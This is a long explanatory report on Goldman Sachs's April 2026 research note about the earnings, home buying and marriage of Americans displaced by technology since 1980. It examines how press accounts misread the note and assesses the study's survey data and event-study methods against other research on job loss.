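# Goldman Sachs's April 2026 findings on home buying and marriage after technology-driven job loss

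## What Goldman Sachs reported in April 2026

On 6 April 2026 the investment bank Goldman Sachs published a research note on Americans who had lost their jobs to technology since 1980. The bank's economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels used surveys that followed workers for years after a job loss. They found that people who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking had slower pay growth over the next decade than other workers. Those who lost a job early in their careers also bought homes later, built up less wealth and were less likely to be married. Mei and Rindels offered this history as a guide to how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect the workers it displaces.

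Goldman's economists write for investors. In a set of slides from the same month, *US Economic Outlook*, their colleague Ronnie Walker (2026) told investors to treat his report as "only a single factor in making their investment decision". The April note comes from the same research operation, and most of the public learned about it from journalists.

Alicia Wallace's CNN article, *Losing your job to AI doesn't just lead to unemployment*, sorted the results into four conclusions, on short-run damage, long-run damage, differences between groups of workers, and the effect of recessions. Nick Lichtenberg's Fortune article, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (2026), gave the fullest account, though its headline emphasised the finding that the youngest workers are not the ones most at risk. Fortune disclosed that its journalists had used generative AI as a research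 tool for the article and that an editor had verified the result. Jennifer Sor's Business Insider article, *Goldman says AI disruption will have a 'scarring effect'* (2026), focused on pay and quoted the economists at length. The Wall Street Journal also covered the note, and the staffing company Kelly Services summarised that coverage a week later in its *Need to Know Briefing* (2026). The main earnings figures agree across all four accounts, apart from some loose wording, so there is little reason to doubt that they reflect what Mei and Rindels wrote.

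### Terms and findings

Displacement means losing a job because the employer cut it, which excludes quitting and dismissal for misconduct or poor work. The April note defines a technology-displaced worker as someone displaced from an occupation that technology was shrinking at the time. Someone in such an occupation whose employer went bankrupt could therefore be included, without evidence that a particular machine had replaced them.

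Economists use "scarring" to mean harm from a job loss that lasts for years after the person is working again, such as lower pay eight years later in a different job. Joe Wilkins, in *People Who Lose Their Job to AI*, an article for the technology site Futurism, objected to the term because it suggests a natural process. He argued that severance rules, job-placement programmes and taxes on automation could all change how a displaced worker fares, so the damage depends partly on policy. His objection to the word is fair, but it doesn't affect the measurements, which describe how workers fared under the US policies in place at the time.

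Real earnings are earnings adjusted for inflation. If a worker's pay and cost of living both rise by 3%, their real earnings stay the same. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, so growth of 20% is 10 percentage points less than growth of 30%.

A longitudinal survey interviews the same people repeatedly over many years. An ordinary survey, which questions a new sample each time, can show how many 35-year-olds own a home this year, but not whether those who lost a job at 27 bought later than the rest.

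With those terms in hand, the findings are short. Compared with other workers, people displaced by technology had:

- a longer search for the next job
- lower pay on returning to work, and slower growth in real earnings for ten years
- later home buying
- slower accumulation of wealth
- a lower chance of being married
- worse results when the job loss fell in a recession

The findings on homes, wealth and marriage are based on early-career workers, those displaced between the ages of 25 and 35. Wallace left out that age limit and attributed the delays to technology-displaced workers in general. Lichtenberg and Kelly Services included it. The limit matters because many Americans first marry or buy a home at those ages, while a worker displaced at 50 has usually already decided whether to do either.

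The housing and wealth findings also overlap to a great extent, since Lichtenberg reported that the early-career group built up less wealth largely because its members delayed buying homes. Mei and Rindels presented the household results as following from the effects on earnings, writing in a passage Sor quoted that the scarring effects "spill over into broader economic outcomes".

### From past technology to AI

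Everything in the list above describes people who lost their jobs to technologies older than generative AI. A note published in April 2026 can include ten years of earnings after a job loss only if the loss happened by the spring of 2016. ChatGPT, which brought generative AI into ordinary offices, came out at the end of 2022.

Mei and Rindels extended the findings about those workers to workers displaced by AI, and they worded this as an inference. AI-driven displacement "could impose lasting costs on affected workers", they wrote, "similarly to previous waves of technological change". The surveys provide direct evidence on whether earlier waves left lasting costs, but data from the 1980s or 1990s cannot settle whether AI will resemble those waves.

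Goldman first looked at the matter directly more than six months later, in a follow-up by Mei published on 29 October 2026 (the "October note"). Nick Lichtenberg (2026) described it in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. The note covers people who since 2025 have lost AI-exposed jobs, meaning jobs with many tasks that current AI can do. Employers may have cut some of these jobs for reasons other than AI. The results Lichtenberg reported cover job searches, unemployment a year later and the kinds of jobs people took in the meantime. They include nothing on home buying or marriage, and workers displaced in 2025 have had little time to show a delay in either.

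### Headlines and retellings

Much of the coverage lost this distinction, usually in the headline. The headline of Wallace's article said that losing your job to AI "leaves lasting scars", but in the text she wrote that AI-driven losses "could" do so, and explained that the economists had looked at the recent past to find out. Wilkins's article says at the top that people who lose their job to AI are "in for a world of pain", but the body describes earlier upheavals such as the arrival of computers in the 1980s. Fast Company's *If you lose your job to AI* (2026) first says that economists do not yet know how AI will change the most vulnerable jobs, then presents the Goldman research as showing that the workers AI hits hardest will struggle to find new ones.

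A reader who sees only these headlines will believe that someone has tracked the marriages and mortgages of people laid off because of AI. Some retellings repeated the error in their text. Mei and Rindels had attributed the lower pay to occupational downgrading, a move into more routine work that requires fewer analytical and interpersonal skills. They thought it likely that "the same technological shifts that eliminated their positions" had also made the workers' skills less valuable. The website SightsInPlus turned this tentative explanation of what happened to workers in past decades into a statement about the present, writing that the workers' expertise "has been devalued by AI".

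The same substitution appears in a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Researchers and officials may consult this database, which collects news of harm from AI and sorts it into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it might. The monitor lists the April note as an incident. The entry, the OECD's *AI-Driven Job Displacement Causes Lasting Socioeconomic Harm in the US*, justifies the label by "evidence of realized harm rather than potential harm" and calls the role of AI in that harm clear and central. But the harm occurred to people displaced by older technologies, so by the monitor's own distinction the note describes a hazard. According to labels on the page, an AI system wrote both the summary and the reasoning, and the OECD warns readers not to report the monitor's contents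 as its official view. The entry probably does not belong in a count of AI incidents, and at least warrants a second look.

In Yahoo Finance's *Goldman Sachs' Blunt Warning To Laid-Off Tech Workers* (2026), Brian Sozzi mistook technology-displaced workers for workers in the technology industry, and went on to discuss layoffs at Amazon, Oracle, Meta and the payments company Block. The April note is about people who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking, whatever their employer's industry. Many of them never worked for a technology company, and a programmer laid off from one in a decade when programming was growing would belong in the comparison group. Kelly Services made a similar mistake when it described that comparison group as workers displaced "in other industries", because the note divides workers by occupation.

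The April note was also confused with other Goldman research. On the day the note came out, and less than three hours before his article on it, Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*, reported a separate estimate by the bank's economists of AI's effect on American jobs. The 16,000 is a net figure. AI had replaced workers in about 25,000 jobs a month over the past year, and new employment where AI helps people do their work had offset part of that loss. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) presented the estimate to the public later in April and added that AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. Sor called this a separate report, but the newsletter writer slopagandist, in *Scar Tissue*, merged the two, as if Goldman had studied forty years of displacement and concluded that AI was erasing 16,000 jobs a month. Forty years of survey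 interviews about what happens to people after they lose their jobs cannot produce a monthly count of jobs lost to AI in 2025 and 2026.

A third Goldman number often appears alongside these two. Wallace and Lichtenberg both mentioned the bank's forecast that AI could displace 6% to 7% of American workers, which Wallace put at about 11 million people. That forecast predates the April note and is not based on the note's surveys. It may be the source of the OECD entry's claim that the harm is "impacting millions of workers".

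The central earnings result was a gap of nearly 10 percentage points in growth over ten years, which Wilkins reported as growth "nearly 10 percent slower". Suppose, as an invented example, that real pay rises over ten years by 30% for never-displaced workers, those with no recorded displacement, and by 20% for technology-displaced workers. The gap is 10 percentage points, but growth is a third slower. Growth 10% slower than 30% would be 27%. Wallace wrote that earnings "were" 10 percentage points below those of non-displaced workers after ten years, which makes a gap in growth sound like a gap in the level of pay. If both groups in the example start at 100, they end at 130 and 120, so the level of pay differs by about 8%. Wilkins also called the effect on pay potentially permanent, but the reported earnings comparison covers only ten years.

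The surveys cover two groups of people, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s, and the job losses date from 1980 onwards. The housing and marriage findings rest on the ages from 25 to 35. Someone born in 1960 was in that age range from 1985 to 1995, and someone born in 1985 was in it from 2010 to 2020. Part of the evidence therefore comes from a housing market and a pattern of marriage quite close to today's.

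### The missing sizes

The press accounts give figures for earnings but only the direction of the difference for home buying and marriage. Wallace wrote of "delayed homeownership" and a lower probability of marriage. Lichtenberg likewise wrote that affected workers delay buying homes and are less likely to be married. Kelly Services, following the Wall Street Journal, wrote that they are more likely to put off milestones such as owning a home. None of them reported how long the delay lasts, what share of the early-career group owned a home by 35, or the percentage-point gap between the groups in the share married. Nor did they report a margin of error for any of these results.

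The phrase "less likely" could describe an effect on marriage large enough to notice among one's own friends, or one so small that only a survey of thousands would detect it. The figure of 10 percentage points that appears in nearly every account refers to earnings growth, not to marriage or home buying.

According to Lichtenberg, the early-career group is less likely to be married "at any given age" than never-displaced peers. This could be because they marry later, because more of them never marry, or because more of them divorce. Kelly Services shortened the finding to "less likely to marry", which picks one of these explanations without evidence. The comparison is also with people who never lost a job, so the gap includes the effect of any layoff, whatever its cause, on a person's chances of marrying. The published accounts do not include an estimate of how much of the gap is due to technology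 in particular.

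## How the study identified technology-driven job loss

To estimate what technology added to the cost of losing a job, Mei and Rindels first had to decide which job losses to attribute to it. Asking people would not have settled the matter, since workers often don't know why an employer cut their job and kept the one at the next desk. The economists sorted workers by occupation instead. In the procedure Lichtenberg described in April, they:

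1. identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most steeply, decade by decade since 1980
2. found survey members who had lost jobs in those occupations
3. followed those people through the rest of their recorded careers
4. compared them with other displaced workers and with never-displaced workers

### Which occupations counted

Because the list changed each decade, workers with the same job title could fall into different groups depending on when they lost their jobs. Presumably, a travel agent who lost a job in 1983, before online booking existed, would count as displaced from a stable occupation, while one who lost a job in 2003 would count as displaced by technology.

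The press accounts do not give the list of occupations, how large a decline put an occupation on it, or the source of the employment figures. They also do not explain how Mei and Rindels decided that technology had caused a decline. Attributing the fall in the number of typists between 1980 and 1990 to technology, for example, takes a judgement or calculation beyond comparing census counts.

A later Goldman note suggests what such a list might contain. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reported that the bank's economist Joseph Briggs examined 25 occupations disrupted by past technology in October 2026. Zhao Ying (赵颖), in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, named all 25, including photo processors, proofreaders, file clerks, meter readers, typists, telephone operators, travel agents and bank tellers. Zhao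 paired several with the technology responsible, such as digital photography, spelling checkers, remotely read meters and cash machines. Employment in the 25 occupations fell by about 25% on average in the five years after the technology arrived, and by nearly 60% among photo processors. Neither journalist reported that Mei and Rindels had used this list, though many of its entries would be obvious candidates for theirs.

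An occupation can shrink without displacing many workers, because employers can leave jobs unfilled when people retire or quit. But Briggs's figures, which Zhao reported, suggest that much of the shrinkage came from people leaving their jobs. The annual departure rate rose in 19 of the 25 occupations, by an average of 3.8 percentage points, while the hiring rate fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. These departures include people who quit, so the figures don't measure layoffs alone.

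The October note by Mei instead used a Labor Department survey of displaced workers to identify people who had lost AI-exposed jobs, Lichtenberg reported. Those jobs may be in occupations that have not shrunk, whereas the April note relied on declines that had already happened.

### The two surveys

The data came from the National Longitudinal Surveys, which are sponsored by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Labor Department's statistical agency. Two surveys in the programme, the National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth that began in 1979 and 1997, fit the press descriptions of the birth years, the number of people and a starting date of 1979. Most of the figures in the table come from the bureau's *NLSY79 Data Overview* and *NLSY97 Data Overview*. The latest count for the 1997 survey comes from the technical note to the bureau's *Labor Market Experience, Education, Partner Status, and Health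 for those Born 1980-1984* (2026). The last row follows from the birth years.

| | 1979 survey | 1997 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Birth years | 1957–1964 | 1980–1984 |
| People in the first round | 12,686 | 8,984 |
| Interviews | yearly to 1994, then every two years | yearly to 2011, then every two years |
| People in a recent round | 6,413 (2022) | 6,569 (2023–24) |
| Years when members were aged 25 to 35 | 1982–2000 | 2005–2020 |

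Nobody in either survey was between 25 and 35 from 2001 to 2004, so the early-career group includes no one who lost a job in the 2001 recession or the weak recovery after it. According to Lichtenberg's account of Briggs's work, the share of Americans in routine jobs dropped sharply in four recessions, including that one.

The two surveys began with a total of 21,670 people, which matches the "more than 20,000" reported in the press. But the 1979 survey later dropped two groups it had oversampled. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after the 1984 interviews it dropped 1,079 members of a military sample, and after the 1990 interviews it dropped 1,643 economically disadvantaged people who were neither Black nor Hispanic. That left 9,964 eligible people in the 1979 survey and 18,948 across both surveys. A count above 20,000 must therefore include some people whose interviews ended by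 1990, and hardly any of them could have provided ten years of earnings data after a job loss.

Others dropped out over time. Interviewers reached more than 90% of eligible members of the 1979 survey in each round until 1993, more than 80% until 2000 and 65.6% in 2020, according to the National Longitudinal Surveys' *Retention vs. Response Rate*. These rates count people who have died as drop-outs. The 2023–24 round of the 1997 survey included 73% of the original members, or 76% of those still living. Drop-out would distort the findings if, say, people who lost a job and moved in with relatives were harder to find than people who had bought a house. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes weights that adjust for non-response and for both surveys' oversampling of Black and Hispanic people, but the weights correct for drop-out only to the extent that the people who stayed resemble those who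 left.

The Bureau's technical note on the 2023–24 interviews is dated May 2026, a month after the April note, so Mei and Rindels probably had data from the younger cohort only up to 2021–22. If so, they could follow members of that cohort for a full ten years only after job losses that occurred by about 2012, when the oldest were 32. Evidence on what happens ten years after a job loss at 34 would have to come from the older cohort, whose members were that age in the 1990s.

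The surveys are well suited to finding displaced workers because researchers can separate layoffs from resignations, see what occupation a person held at the time, and count the weeks until the next job. For each employer, the 1979 survey records the person's occupation, industry, rate of pay, start and stop dates, and reason for leaving, according to the National Longitudinal Surveys documentation. Interviewers also asked how many weeks people had spent looking for work or on layoff during gaps within a job, according to the National Longitudinal Surveys' *Work History Job- and Gap-specific Survey Items*. The 1997 survey has a week-by-week work record from January 1994. When someone returns after missing a round, interviewers ask about all the time since the last interview, which fills in the missing job history as far as the person can remember it.

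Information on homes is less complete. From 1979 to 1982, interviewers asked whether the respondent or a spouse owned a home, had savings or owned a vehicle, but not what any of these were worth, according to the National Longitudinal Surveys guide to the asset questions. The 1997 survey does cover a home's market value, purchase price and mortgage. However, according to a note in the National Longitudinal Surveys' *Asterisk Table*, only members living independently get the asset questions, and at varied ages. A 27-year-old who moves back in with her parents after a layoff might therefore have a gap in her asset record just when researchers most need the data.

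Both surveys cover marriage, and the 1997 survey also covers dating and cohabitation. In its tables on the 1997 cohort, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts separated spouses as married and gives unmarried couples who have lived together for at least a month their own category. If Mei and Rindels did the same, some of the people they found "less likely to be married" were living with a partner. The Bureau has released a trial file that puts a few questions from both surveys into a common format. It includes marital status but not yet home ownership, so anyone comparing home buying across the cohorts has to reconcile the two surveys' questions themselves.

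### The event-study equation

Economists usually analyse data like these with an event study, a statistical model that lines people up by the number of years before or after an event. The press accounts do not print the equation Mei and Rindels used. A standard version for two kinds of job loss is:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \sum_{k \neq -1} \delta_k D^k_{it} + \sum_{k \neq -1} \theta_k \,(T_i \times D^k_{it}) + \beta X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

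- $y_{it}$ is the outcome for person $i$ in year $t$. It might be the logarithm of real earnings, or a variable equal to 1 if the person owns a home and 0 if not.
- $\alpha_i$ is the person effect, which absorbs everything about someone that stays the same throughout, such as family background.
- $\gamma_t$ is the year effect, which absorbs whatever happened to everyone in that year. A national rise in mortgage rates is one example, though the housing crash of 2008 hit some places much harder than others and a year effect cannot remove that difference.
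- $D^k_{it}$ equals 1 if year $t$ is $k$ years after the person's job loss, and 0 otherwise. For a never-displaced worker it is always 0. Negative values of $k$ stand for years before the loss.
- $\delta_k$ is the gap that has opened by year $k$ between other displaced workers and never-displaced workers. The sum leaves out $k = -1$, so the gap is relative to the year before the job loss.
- $T_i$ equals 1 for a technology-displaced worker and 0 for everyone else, and $\theta_k$ is the additional gap for technology-displaced workers.
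- $X_{it}$ stands for other things that change over time, mainly age, and $\beta$ for their effects.
- $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever remains unexplained.

Some made-up salaries illustrate how the person effects work. A woman earned $50,000 before losing her job to technology and earns $55,000 ten years later, adjusted for inflation. Over the same period, the pay of a man who was never displaced rose from $60,000 to $72,000. She now earns $17,000 less than he does, but $10,000 of that gap existed before she lost her job. The event study instead compares her 10% pay growth with his 20%. If her pay had also grown 20%, she would earn $60,000, so the estimated cost of the job loss is $5,000 a year.

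If a third worker lost a job in a stable occupation and her pay grew by 15%, the method can separate the effect of technology from the effect of job loss in general. Comparing the technology-displaced worker with the never-displaced worker gives the full effect of the job loss, $\delta_k + \theta_k$, which is 10 percentage points of growth. Comparing the technology-displaced worker with the third worker gives the additional effect of technology, $\theta_k$, which is 5 points. These gaps match the ones Goldman reported for earnings, nearly 10 points and 5 points. The published marriage finding corresponds to the full effect because it uses only never-displaced workers for comparison.

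Homeownership and marriage depend more on age than pay does, so comparing displaced early-career workers with never-displaced workers even two years older could produce a gap by itself. The reported wording, that early-career workers were less likely to be married "at any given age", suggests that Mei and Rindels compared people of the same age. But they may have only compared the share married at each age, without person effects, which would count any difference that existed before the job loss as a result of it.

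Comparing people who lost jobs with the never-displaced group probably exaggerates the effect of a job loss. A member of the 1979 survey belongs to that group only if they avoided displacement in every year on record, which can mean four decades. People who manage that probably have better health, steadier employers and more luck than average. A common remedy is to compare each person who lost a job with similar people who still had theirs that year, including some who lost them later. The press accounts do not mention that Mei and Rindels tried this.

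### Whether technology took the job

Sorting by occupation can count people who lost their jobs to a bankruptcy or a merger as displaced by technology. It can also miss people whose employers automated their work while their occupation as a whole was growing, and count them among the other displaced workers. If both kinds of error occur at random, they make the two groups more alike, and the extra harm from technology-driven job loss looks smaller than it is.

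Errors in the records also make it harder to identify job losses caused by technology. The National Longitudinal Surveys documentation warns researchers about miscoding when they compare a worker's industry across interviews, and the industry classification changed in 2002. Occupation codes also depend on people's descriptions of their work, so they are probably not much more accurate. Checking individual cases would require records of what technology each employer had installed and when, and the press accounts don't mention any such records.

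Choosing occupations because their employment fell creates a subtler problem. Workers who lose jobs in a shrinking occupation usually struggle to find similar work, whatever caused the decline. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement*, avoided this problem by starting from the technology. They measured how closely the text of breakthrough patents resembled descriptions of each occupation's tasks. Glass workers, for example, scored high in the early 1900s because their tasks resembled those in a patent entitled "Method of Making glass sheets", for a machine that replaced skilled glass blowers. The researchers then looked at what happened to the workers and found that employment and earnings fell in occupations with higher scores.

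A patent that resembles someone's work might describe a tool that helps the worker, so resemblance alone doesn't identify a threat. To check, Kogan and colleagues built a second index from the patent language that best predicted falling employment. Its correlation with their original measure was about 75%, and they concluded that the original measure mainly captured technology that displaces labour. Scoring Goldman's occupations this way would show whether the declines followed inventions aimed at the tasks in those occupations. No press account reports that Mei and Rindels did this, although the patent results make their general premise more believable.

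### Trade and offshoring

Some of the occupations that technology shrank were also losing work to other countries. Briggs's chart of routine jobs includes clerks, secretaries and factory machine operators. Over the same decades, imports closed American factories and companies moved clerical work abroad. When imports close a town's main factory, hundreds of people look for work there at once, and house prices may fall as well. If those people are counted as displaced by technology, the estimate of technology's effect will include their difficulties and could be too large.

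One check for the effect of imports is to compare only people who worked in the same industry in the same year. A surge in imported furniture affects the whole furniture industry, so comparing two furniture workers in different occupations removes its effect. Kogan and colleagues made this comparison and also removed shocks that affected an occupation in every industry at once. Their results did not change. The second adjustment was possible because their exposure measure can differ between clerks in one industry and clerks in another. Goldman's classification, as reported, puts all clerks in the same decade in the same group, so only the industry comparison is possible. A simpler check would be to drop the industries most exposed to imports and see whether the findings hold. Neither check appears in the press accounts.

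Even a careful check would leave some cases unresolved. For example, cheap international phone and data links made it practical to move call centres overseas, so their staff lost their jobs to both offshoring and technology.

### Differences that came before the job loss

Employers choose whom to lay off, and they may pick people whose work has been slipping, perhaps because of illness or trouble at home. The same troubles can delay marriage or buying a home. Person effects account for constant differences, such as always having earned less, but not for circumstances that were already getting worse before the layoff. Marriage can also affect earnings, which makes it even harder to tell which change came first.

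The usual test checks whether the two groups were on the same path before the job loss. If they were, $\delta_k$ and $\theta_k$ should be close to zero for $k = -2$, $-3$ and earlier. Researchers can also restrict the sample to people who lost their jobs when a whole workplace closed, since strong and weak workers alike lose their jobs in a closure. The press accounts mention neither test. Comparing against other displaced workers partly addresses the problem, because those workers also lost jobs. The comparison fails if people who become file clerks were already heading toward different rates of home buying and marriage than people who become nurses.

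The test on earlier years is weakest for the findings on homes and marriage. Someone who lost a job at 26 has only a few adult years on record before the loss, and most people that young neither owned a home nor had a spouse. Two groups can have the same marriage rate at 23 because hardly anyone has married yet, even if their rates would have differed by 30 without any layoffs. Matching people on information the surveys collected when they were teenagers, including family background, schooling and test scores, would work better for this group. Both surveys have this information, but it is unclear from accounts of the study whether Mei and Rindels used it.

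### Small groups

Although the original sample had 21,670 people, the groups needed to study technology-driven job loss could be small. Suppose that a fifth of the sample lost a job between ages 25 and 35, and that a fifth of those worked in shrinking occupations. These fractions are guesses for illustration, and they leave about 870 people. If a quarter of those lost the job in a recession, about 220 remain. For a share near 50%, the margin of error is roughly 3 percentage points in a simple random sample of 870 and roughly 7 in one of 220. An effect on marriage of 2 or 3 points would be hard to tell from chance in the larger group and impossible in the smaller one.

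Interviewing the same 220 people ten times adds little information, because someone who is married at one interview is usually still married at the next. The remedy is to publish group sizes and a margin of error for each result, then test whether the finding appears in each cohort separately. If it appeared both in people who were in their late twenties in the 1980s and in people who reached that age after 2005, it would be hard to attribute to chance. The press accounts give neither group sizes nor separate results for the two cohorts.

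## From job loss to a decade of lower earnings growth

Mei and Rindels found that technology-displaced workers took about a month longer to find a new job than other displaced workers, and returned to lower pay. Their real earnings fell by more than 3% on re-employment, "compared with negligible losses for workers displaced from more stable occupations", as Mei wrote in a passage that appears in HR Grapevine's *'FOBO'* (2026), an article for personnel managers. Lichtenberg and Sor described the 3% as a gap between the two groups, which is nearly the same figure because the other displaced workers lost almost nothing.

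For someone earning $60,000 a year, an extra month without work costs $5,000 in pay, and a 3% pay cut costs $1,800 a year. The larger loss built up over the ten years after displacement, when the real earnings of technology-displaced workers grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of never-displaced workers, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Sor reported that their risk of becoming unemployed again also stayed elevated for the full ten years. These are averages, and the losses varied with age, education and the state of the economy.

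Other displaced workers went back to work at roughly their old pay, yet over the decade their earnings grew about 5 points less than those of never-displaced workers. Most of their loss must have built up after they found a new job. Among technology-displaced workers, too, a gap of about 3% at the start grew to nearly 10 points. Smaller raises at a new employer could explain part of the widening, and further unemployment could explain more. Someone who is out of work for five weeks loses almost 10% of that year's earnings even if their weekly pay hasn't changed. Time out of work would affect Goldman's figure only if Mei and Rindels measured annual earnings rather than a rate of pay, which is unclear from the press accounts.

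### Ten points of growth in dollars

The 10 points are a gap in earnings growth, though Wallace described them as a gap in the level of earnings. The note's wording, quoted by Lichtenberg, is that earnings "grow nearly 10 percentage points less". For example, suppose three people each earn $60,000 before two of them lose their jobs. The growth rates in this example are invented, but the gaps between them match the note's.

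| Worker | Real growth over ten years | Pay after ten years | Shortfall against the first worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never displaced | 20% | $72,000 | none |
| Displaced from a stable occupation | 15% | $69,000 | 4.2% |
| Displaced by technology | 10% | $66,000 | 8.3% |

The technology-displaced worker ends up $6,000 a year behind the never-displaced worker, which is 8.3% of $72,000. The exact shortfall depends on how fast pay was growing for everyone else. If never-displaced workers' pay grows by $g$ per cent, a 10-point gap in growth produces a gap in pay of

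$$\frac{10}{100 + g}$$

The gap in pay is 10% with no growth and about 7% with growth of 40%. Economists often measure growth in logarithms, where a gap of 0.10 means pay is about 9.5% lower whatever the growth rate. So Wallace's wording overstates the gap in pay, though probably not by much.

The third worker also earns $6,000 more than before the job loss. Pay can rise even when its growth slows, so the "yearslong pay cut" in the headline of Sor's article may be a cut only relative to what the worker would otherwise have earned. The published figures don't include the actual growth rate for never-displaced workers, so readers can't tell from them whether the average technology-displaced worker ended the decade above or below their old salary.

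If the gap in the example widens by the same amount each year, the technology-displaced worker earns $33,000 less over the ten years than the never-displaced worker. That is about 5% of the never-displaced worker's total earnings, a smaller percentage than the gap in the final year. The 5% excludes the extra month of job-hunting and any initial pay cut.

### Occupational downgrading

Mei and Rindels called occupational downgrading "a key mechanism" behind these losses. A hypothetical travel agent, for example, has spent ten years learning fare rules, booking codes and which tour operators are slow to pay refunds. Her agency pays her well for this knowledge because customers can't easily get it elsewhere. Then airlines and hotels put their prices online, and customers start booking for themselves.

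A technology that removes a job usually makes the same work cheaper for every employer in the trade, so the skills used in that job lose value everywhere at about the same time. When a travel agent loses her job to online booking, rival agencies are also losing customers and cutting staff. If her agency had gone bankrupt only because it was badly run, a rival could have hired her to do the same work at similar pay.

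She spends some extra weeks looking for another agency job before giving up on the trade. She can still offer a good telephone manner and fast typing, but so can plenty of other applicants. She takes a job in a call centre, answering questions from a script. The work is more routine than her old job and requires less judgement, and her ten years of experience count for little when the employer sets her pay. Her raises over the next decade start from that lower base. Scripted work is also fairly easy to automate, which may be one reason the risk of unemployment stays high for so long.

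A skill can lose much of its value even for people who still use it. After American factories adopted machines for blowing window glass, employers cut the wages of blowers and their assistants, and by 1905 the cut had reached 40%, according to a 1934 history that Kogan and colleagues quoted in their earlier paper on patents. *Occupational Routine-Intensity and the Costs of Job Loss* (Blien, Dauth and Roth, 2019) studied mass layoffs in Germany between 1980 and 2010 and found that workers from more routine jobs were more likely to change occupation afterwards and tended to end up near the bottom of the new occupation's pay range.

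Mei and Rindels could see from the surveys which jobs people moved into, but they only inferred that technology had lowered the value of those workers' skills. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, tested the idea more directly. They used a near-complete collection of online job advertisements to calculate how much the share that listed computer or software skills had risen in each occupation between 2007 and 2017. They then used a federal survey of displaced workers to examine the pay of people who had lost jobs in those occupations.

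Earnings fell further in occupations where computer requirements had risen more. In Braxton and Taska's 2022 online appendix, which covers 6,742 displaced workers, an increase in requirements that was one standard deviation larger was associated with earnings about 3.4% lower after the job loss. A standard deviation measures how widely the increases varied across occupations. Workers who changed occupation suffered most of the extra loss, as Braxton and Taska explained in their summary for the Stone Centre, *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*. Among workers who changed, nearly 80% of those from the most exposed occupations moved to one with lower computer requirements, compared with about 30% of those from the least exposed.

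The extra loss was about the same for people who found work within seven weeks as for those who took longer. Most skills don't become outdated in seven weeks, so these workers' skills had probably lost value to other employers while they still had their old jobs. That could also explain why a worker whose reviews were fine a month ago can find, after a layoff, that no other employer will match her salary.

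Braxton and Taska illustrated the mechanism with a simple model. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of the people who lose jobs in an occupation lack the skills for the new technology and drop to lower-paid work, at a cost of $\eta$ each. The rest can use the technology and gain $\gamma$ each. Average pay falls if the losses outweigh the gains:

$$\pi\eta > (1-\pi)\gamma, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad \pi > \frac{\gamma}{\eta+\gamma}$$

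If displaced workers who lack the skills for a new technology move to jobs that pay 20% less, and those who have the skills earn 5% more, the group's average pay falls when more than a fifth lack the skills. Average pay can therefore fall among people who lose jobs in an occupation even if the technology raises pay in that occupation and most of them do fine.

The most recent version of the patent research shows a similar split between newcomers and established workers. In *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023, revised November 2025), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues used the AI model GPT-4 to sort each occupation's tasks into routine and non-routine. They classed breakthrough patents that resembled routine tasks as labour-saving and those that resembled non-routine tasks as labour-augmenting, meaning they make workers more productive. Labour-augmenting technology increased employment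 in the affected jobs and raised new entrants' earnings, but the earnings of people already in those jobs fell modestly. That fall is hard to explain unless older skills lost some value, since demand for the work itself had risen.

### How much technology adds to the cost of a layoff

By Goldman's figures, technology accounts for about half of the damage to technology-displaced workers, or 5 of the nearly 10 points. Braxton and Taska estimated that technological change accounts for a similar share, 45%, of the decline in earnings after job loss, but their estimate covers displaced workers in general, including those from occupations that had changed very little.

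The two studies also disagree about which workers technology has harmed. Braxton and Taska found that the occupations with the fastest-rising computer requirements were neither growing nor shrinking on average, and that their pay was rising. Architects had the largest increase in computer requirements. Under Goldman's method, an architect who lost her job because she couldn't use the new design software would probably count as displaced from a stable occupation. If there are many such workers, the 5-point gap understates the harm from technology.

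German records support that reading. *This Job Ain't What It Used to Be* (Ivanov, 2024), a preliminary draft, measured how much the main tasks in a worker's occupation had changed between the year she entered it and the year before her workplace closed. Workers whose occupations had changed most lost up to 90% more earnings than similar workers whose occupations had hardly changed. Longer unemployment and switches to other occupations explained most of the difference, and workers who returned to the same occupation had no systematic extra loss. Studying plant closures also avoided the problem of employers choosing to lay off the workers with the most outdated skills.

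Other researchers have found a larger penalty than Goldman did. In *Consequences of job loss for routine workers*, Yakymovych (2022) found that people in Sweden who lost routine jobs in mass layoffs lost an extra year's worth of earnings and spent an extra 180 days unemployed, compared with people who lost non-routine jobs. In the $60,000 example, the technology-displaced worker earns $16,500 less over the decade than the worker from a stable occupation. Adding $5,000 for the extra month of searching brings the total to a little over a third of a year's pay. Some of the difference must come from the Swedish study's focus on mass layoffs, where many people with the same skills start looking for work at the same time.

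The economist Sarah Bana came closest to Goldman's way of sorting workers. Using the American survey of displaced workers, she compared people who had lost jobs in different occupations in the same state and year. Those from shrinking occupations were out of work for significantly longer and earned less once they found a job. She measured short-term changes in employment, regardless of their cause. Her result makes the direction of Goldman's finding more believable, but also suggests that some of the 5 points reflects the difficulty of leaving any shrinking occupation, whether or not a new technology is involved.

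### Losses after mass layoffs

Economists documented lasting earnings losses from layoffs long before they tried to isolate the role of technology. The best-known estimate comes from *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), which found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms lost an average of 25% of their annual earnings over the long term.

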